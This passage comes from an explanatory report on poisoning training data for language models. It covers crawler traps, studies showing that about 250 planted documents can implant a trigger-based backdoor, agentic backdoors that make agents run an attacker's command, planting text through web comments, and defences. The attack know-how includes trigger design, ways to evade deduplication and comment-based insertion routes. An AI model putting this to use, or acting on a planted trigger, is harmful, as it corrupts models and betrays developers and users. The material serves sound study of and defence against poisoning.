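A maze can also increase the load it is meant to reduce. Bots once requested about 4,000 addresses a second from Nagy's maze, which took his server offline for a few hours. The load fell considerably when he began cutting those connections instead of serving garbage. Alibaba's Qwen crawler overwhelmed Silvers's server in a similar way.

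The evidence on detection is weaker. Unique addresses are a sound way to recognise a returning bot, and Nagy said almost every robot that visits him now requests them. But the 99% figure describes his traffic, not the accuracy of his software. Cloudflare says it identifies bots with high confidence but does not publish how many it misses or how many people it wrongly flags.

### No measured damage to models

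The makers of the four tools have not published any training experiment showing that the tools harm models, and no independent experiment seems to exist. Zhang and colleagues did not train models on the output they collected. Cloudflare says its decoys significantly reduce crawlers' ability to gather enough useful text for training, but it provides no measurements. The United Nations University suggests, also without measurements, that traps could lead to model collapse, a progressive decline in models that train on generated text.

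Experiments on other kinds of junk suggest that AI Labyrinth's text is the least likely to harm a model. It is fluent and true, so it should mainly displace other text, and it might teach a model some science. A site owner who uses it can still keep the site's real content out of a crawler's collection.

Markov text is probably not much worse. Each word is followed by the same words, with the same probabilities, as in the source, so the text barely changes what a model should predict from a very short context. Over longer stretches, it is recognisable as nonsense. Mohri and colleagues trained large models that coped with eight times as much shuffled text as normal text, and shuffling destroys even more of the word order.

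Poison Fountain could more plausibly do harm, because false text can change the answer a model learns, and using a larger model does not fix this. But its errors rarely reinforce each other. Each error the human checkers confirmed appeared only once in the 2,000 documents. If 1,000 pages state a fact correctly and one page gets it wrong, a perfect learner's loss on the right answer rises by only 0.001.

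Faulty logic could matter more, because a model might learn a general habit of making mistakes from many different examples. If Poison Fountain supplied 1% of a model's training code and the model could not distinguish that code from the rest, about 0.7% of the files it generated might contain an error learned from this source. Ordinary code has bugs too, so detecting the difference would take a careful experiment.

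Poison Fountain generates a new document for every request, which helps its output survive deduplication but also keeps any one false claim from becoming common. An attacker could make a claim common and still avoid deduplication by repeating it in many different wordings. Planting a backdoor can take as few as 250 documents.

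## A few hundred planted documents

Planting a backdoor takes very little text, because a backdoor changes what a model does after one rare phrase, called the trigger, and almost nothing else. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger, whether it had 600 million parameters or 13 billion. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The same number of off-topic documents should do no measurable harm, because they have no trigger and teach no single behaviour.

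### Seventy-two models

Earlier research measured planted text as a share of the corpus. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters and found that a gibberish backdoor worked when planted text made up 0.001% of the tokens. Every model trained on 100 billion tokens, so the results could not show whether the attack depended on the share of planted text or the total amount. If it depends on the share, longer training runs are safer because an attacker has to supply more text.

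Souly and colleagues separated the two by training each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, so larger models saw more text. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents at random positions, each containing the trigger followed by random tokens. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text. With three runs per setting, this came to 72 models.

To test a model, the team had it continue ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. A rise of more than 50 meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 or 500 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the backdoor never worked. These are the shares of the training tokens, using the average document length of 1,680 tokens:

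| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of 100 documents (failed) | Share of 250 documents (worked) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0014% | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00042% | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.00012% | 0.00030% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.000065% | 0.00016% |

Planted documents failed in the smallest model when they made up 0.0014% of the training data, but worked in the largest at a share about nine times lower, so their share of the data cannot decide whether they work.

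The team also tested a backdoor that switches the model's output from English to German. They resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from about a quarter of the way through, halfway through and near the end of its original training. The backdoor took about the same number of planted examples each time, so earlier training on clean text did not make the model harder to backdoor. A model with this backdoor scored within one percentage point of the original on eight standard benchmarks, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor.

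### Why clean text does not dilute a trigger

The formula for a perfect learner from the start of this report explains most of this. Let λ be the share of planted text, q its distribution and p that of clean text. If the input x contains the trigger, it never occurs in clean text, so p(x) = 0 and

P(y | x) = λ q(x) q(y | x) / [λ q(x)] = q(y | x)

The share λ cancels. However small it is, the planted documents are the only evidence about what follows the trigger. A false statement about a common subject is different, because it competes with true ones. Suppose 250 documents say that the capital of France is Copenhagen:

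| Times the corpus says "Paris" | Probability of "Copenhagen" | Probability of gibberish after a trigger in 250 documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 20% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 0.25% | 100% |
| 1 million | 0.025% | 100% |

A perfect learner would need only one planted document, but real models need more because each document changes the parameters only a little, and training on other text may partly undo the change. Souly and colleagues found that models needed more examples to learn the language-switching backdoor when many of the examples fell in the same batch. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on planted text.

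The reason the number hardly changes with model size is less obvious. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the greater amount of clean text. The biography experiments allow a rough check. In those experiments, the lowest frequency at which a model of size N learned a fact fell as 1/N^1.15. If the training text grows in proportion to N, the number of appearances needed changes as N/N^1.15, or 1/N^0.15. It therefore falls by only about 37% from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

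However, by the same reasoning, a model of fixed size should need four times as many planted documents when it trains on four times as much text. The two smaller models needed less than 2.5 times as many, since 100 documents were too few with half the usual text and 250 were enough with twice the usual text. The lack of competing examples probably matters more here than capacity.

The near-constant number of planted examples an attack needs can still rise slightly as clean data increases. Souly and colleagues also planted backdoors during fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The curve they fitted for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo implies that a hundredfold increase in clean examples raises the number of planted examples needed for 80% success by about a sixth.

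### When clean examples strengthen a backdoor

Clean text can even help a backdoor form. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 600 examples in which a user named Michael asks for the name of a bird and gets an obsolete one from an 1838 book. Earlier research had found that training on such answers can make a model adopt a 19th-century persona beyond the subject of birds. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on these examples alone showed the persona in 8.1% of replies to unrelated questions from Michael. Adding 20,000 examples with other users' names and modern bird names raised the rate to 71.9%, while replies to other users rarely showed the persona.

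Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression. Let *a* be how strongly the model links the persona with naming birds, and *b* how strongly it links the persona with the name Michael. The planted examples always contain both birds and the name, so they only require that a + b = 1, and training tends to put most of the weight on *a*. Adding clean examples, which contain birds without Michael or the persona, forces *a* to 0 and therefore *b* to 1. The unrelated test questions contain only the name, so the persona appears only when training includes the clean examples.

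The clean examples have to resemble the planted ones for this to work. Unrelated instruction data did not produce the effect by itself. The effect also required enough planted examples. A 4-billion-parameter Gemma model reached 77.3% with 600 of them but only 7.7% with 100. These results come from fine-tuning, and nobody has shown the same effect in pretraining. But a web corpus already contains a lot of text that resembles a planted document except for the trigger, so adding more clean text looks like a poor defence.

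### What 250 irrelevant documents would do

Off-topic text lacks both features that let a few hundred documents create a backdoor. Suppose 250 pump manuals are in the training text of the 13-billion-parameter model. They share no rare phrase that always leads to the same behaviour, and their part numbers follow different words in each manual. At most, the model gets slightly better at continuing pump manuals. If the manuals are as long as the planted documents and teach the model nothing, both versions of the scaling formula predict that replacing other text with them raises the loss by about 0.0000001.

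Contamination that lowers a model's quality on all text is diffuse, and its effect does depend on its share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained matched pairs of models, one on clean text and one on text with a share ε of corrupted tokens. The relative rise in perplexity on clean text roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C ε^a

The measured exponent *a* was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training time. By a simple argument, *a* should be 2, because contamination shifts the best parameters by a distance proportional to its share ε, and the loss near a minimum grows with the square of that distance. Halving the share should then cut the harm to a quarter. Halder and colleagues suggest that the measured exponent behaves differently because much of what a model learns comes from rare examples, and training stops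 before the model has fully fitted them. This part of their theory depends on assumptions about the model's loss surface.

The exponent *a* makes little practical difference at very small shares. Suppose that corrupting 1% of the text raises perplexity by 1%. Corrupting 0.00016% would then raise it by 0.00016% if *a* is 1, and by about 0.013% if *a* is 0.5. These figures extrapolate well below the data of Halder and colleagues, who used larger shares than the backdoor studies did because they wanted to measure general damage.

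### After further training

Later training on clean text can weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues trained their language-switching models for at least 1,700 more steps without planted examples, the backdoor's success rate fell slowly, at a pace that depended on how the planted examples had been distributed. Short fine-tuning on 2,000 German questions with English answers reduced the success rate almost to zero. This fine-tuning directly opposed the planted behaviour, which a developer can do only if they know or guess what the behaviour is.

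Zhang and colleagues found a similar divide. Their gibberish backdoor still worked after models were fine-tuned on good answers and then on preferences between pairs of answers, in some models on nearly every prompt. A backdoor meant to make models comply with harmful requests did not measurably survive, even though planted text made up 0.1% of the tokens. This may be because safety training includes many examples of refusing harmful requests, while few developers would think to train against gibberish after an unknown phrase. The small models may also have been too weak to learn the harmful behaviour properly, since they often produced incoherent text when the trigger was present.

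Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour in a longer training process. They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, then used clean data for fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run an attacker's command. One trigger was a string that never occurs in normal text, and the other was a company's name in a file path, which could appear without the attacker's help.

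The table gives the results after all stages for the more effective of two kinds of planted text, at 0.1% of the tokens. A prompt counts as a success if the agent produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts:

| Parameters | Rare string | Ordinary file path | Ordinary file path, average single attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
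| 4 billion | 10.5% | 92.7% | 50.9% |

The backdoor grew stronger with model size, although results varied a lot between runs. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the backdoor's success rate with the file path ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. The planted text did not reduce the models' general abilities. At 4 billion parameters, the average benchmark score was 58.5% with planted text and 58.3% without it.

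These results do not show that 250 documents would be enough for agents. The 0.1% share was about 500,000 planted documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500 in a single run of the largest model, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. Their documents were much shorter than those of Souly and colleagues, so 2,500 of them held about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the 250 gibberish documents. With roughly the same amount of text, a command that had to survive further training was therefore much harder to plant than gibberish measured right after pretraining.

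It is also unknown whether the number stays constant in much larger models. The 13-billion-parameter model is the largest in these pretraining experiments, and DeepSeek-V4 was trained on more than 120 times as many tokens. Hu and colleagues expect large commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, because success was still rising at 4 billion parameters, but they have no direct evidence.

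### Web comments as a way into the corpus

An attacker also has to get text into the training data. Graf and colleagues studied comment sections, which let strangers add text to pages they do not own. They estimate the chance that a comment aimed at a randomly chosen crawled page ends up in a corpus as

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment captured) × P(page passes filters)

Graf and colleagues found signs of a comment system on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl. Given the earlier survival rates for text extraction and the Dolma 3 filters, a planted comment would reach the corpus from about 0.13% of pages (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055). An attacker would have to try between 100,000 and 1 million pages to get 250 comments into the corpus, which they consider feasible with automation.

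This estimate is probably too high for an ordinary attacker. It includes every page with a comment system, but in a larger count by the same team, only about 23% of such pages let people post without an account. Including only those pages lowers the estimate to about 0.03%. Graf and colleagues also acknowledge that websites may have bot protections that do not appear in a page's HTML. They did not post anything on real sites and tested only one filtering pipeline, and commercial crawlers may collect different pages than Common Crawl does.

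The estimate also cannot simply be combined with the 250-document result. The comments in the simulation averaged about 50 tokens, so 250 of them contain only 3% as much planted text as Souly and colleagues used. No experiment has tested whether 250 texts that short would work.

Graf and colleagues tested whether comment-like text can change a model's preferences. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that included short questions and answers favouring one company over a rival, with no trigger. Planted text making up 0.001% of the tokens raised the rate at which the largest model preferred the favoured company from 52.5% to 63.7%. That share is about 520,000 tokens, equivalent to some 10,000 comments.

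Clean instruction tuning removed most of this effect, leaving the largest model at 53.6%, compared with 51.3% for a clean model. Larger models kept less of the effect than smaller ones, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found for commands. The two studies differed in the behaviour planted, the later training and the range of model sizes, so model size alone does not predict whether planted behaviour will last.

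Advertisements did not prove a workable way to plant text. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements, because ads load only when a browser runs the page's scripts. Even when a browser loaded them, most appeared in separate frames that text extraction does not read.

### Defences

Graf and colleagues propose three changes to data pipelines:

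- Extraction software could remove comments or filter them separately from the main text.
- Filters could give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account.
- Developers could compare copies of a page from different crawls and treat newly added comments as riskier.

Websites can also require accounts, limit how often people post and moderate repetitive comments. Changes to a few popular platforms could have a large effect, since WordPress accounted for 85% of the pages with comments.

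A filter has to catch most planted documents, but not all of them. For the gibberish backdoor, the threshold is between 100 and 250 documents. If an attacker plants 1,000, a filter has to remove between 75% and 90% of them, and if the attacker plants 10,000, between 97.5% and 99%. Zhang and colleagues expect perplexity filters to catch some gibberish, but they think fluent planted text would pass most filters.

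Some developers rewrite web pages with a language model to improve their quality, which also removes most of the more artificial kinds of planted text. Graf and colleagues found that gibberish paired with a trigger survived rewriting in 1.2% of documents. In a separate test with harmful answers, the trigger survived in 6.7%. Fluent claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%, so rewriting is a much weaker defence against false or biased statements.

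Checking suspicious documents by training a model on them alone may give false reassurance. In the bird experiment, the planted examples had little effect until the researchers added clean ones. A test should therefore include ordinary text of the same kind.

Other defences apply after training. Souly and colleagues list methods that look for unusual strings in prompts, try to reconstruct triggers, alter prompts so that a trigger no longer works, retrain or prune the model, or search its internals for signs of a backdoor. But unusual strings are common in real prompts, and a trigger such as a normal file path would not stand out. For agents, Hu and colleagues instead recommend controlling what the model can do. Whatever triggers the harmful behaviour, an agent can do less damage if it runs in an isolated environment with few permissions and needs a person's approval for risky commands.

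Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several rates, to find out how vulnerable full-size models are. The developers could then measure which backdoors survive every stage of training, and test detection methods on backdoors whose triggers they already know.
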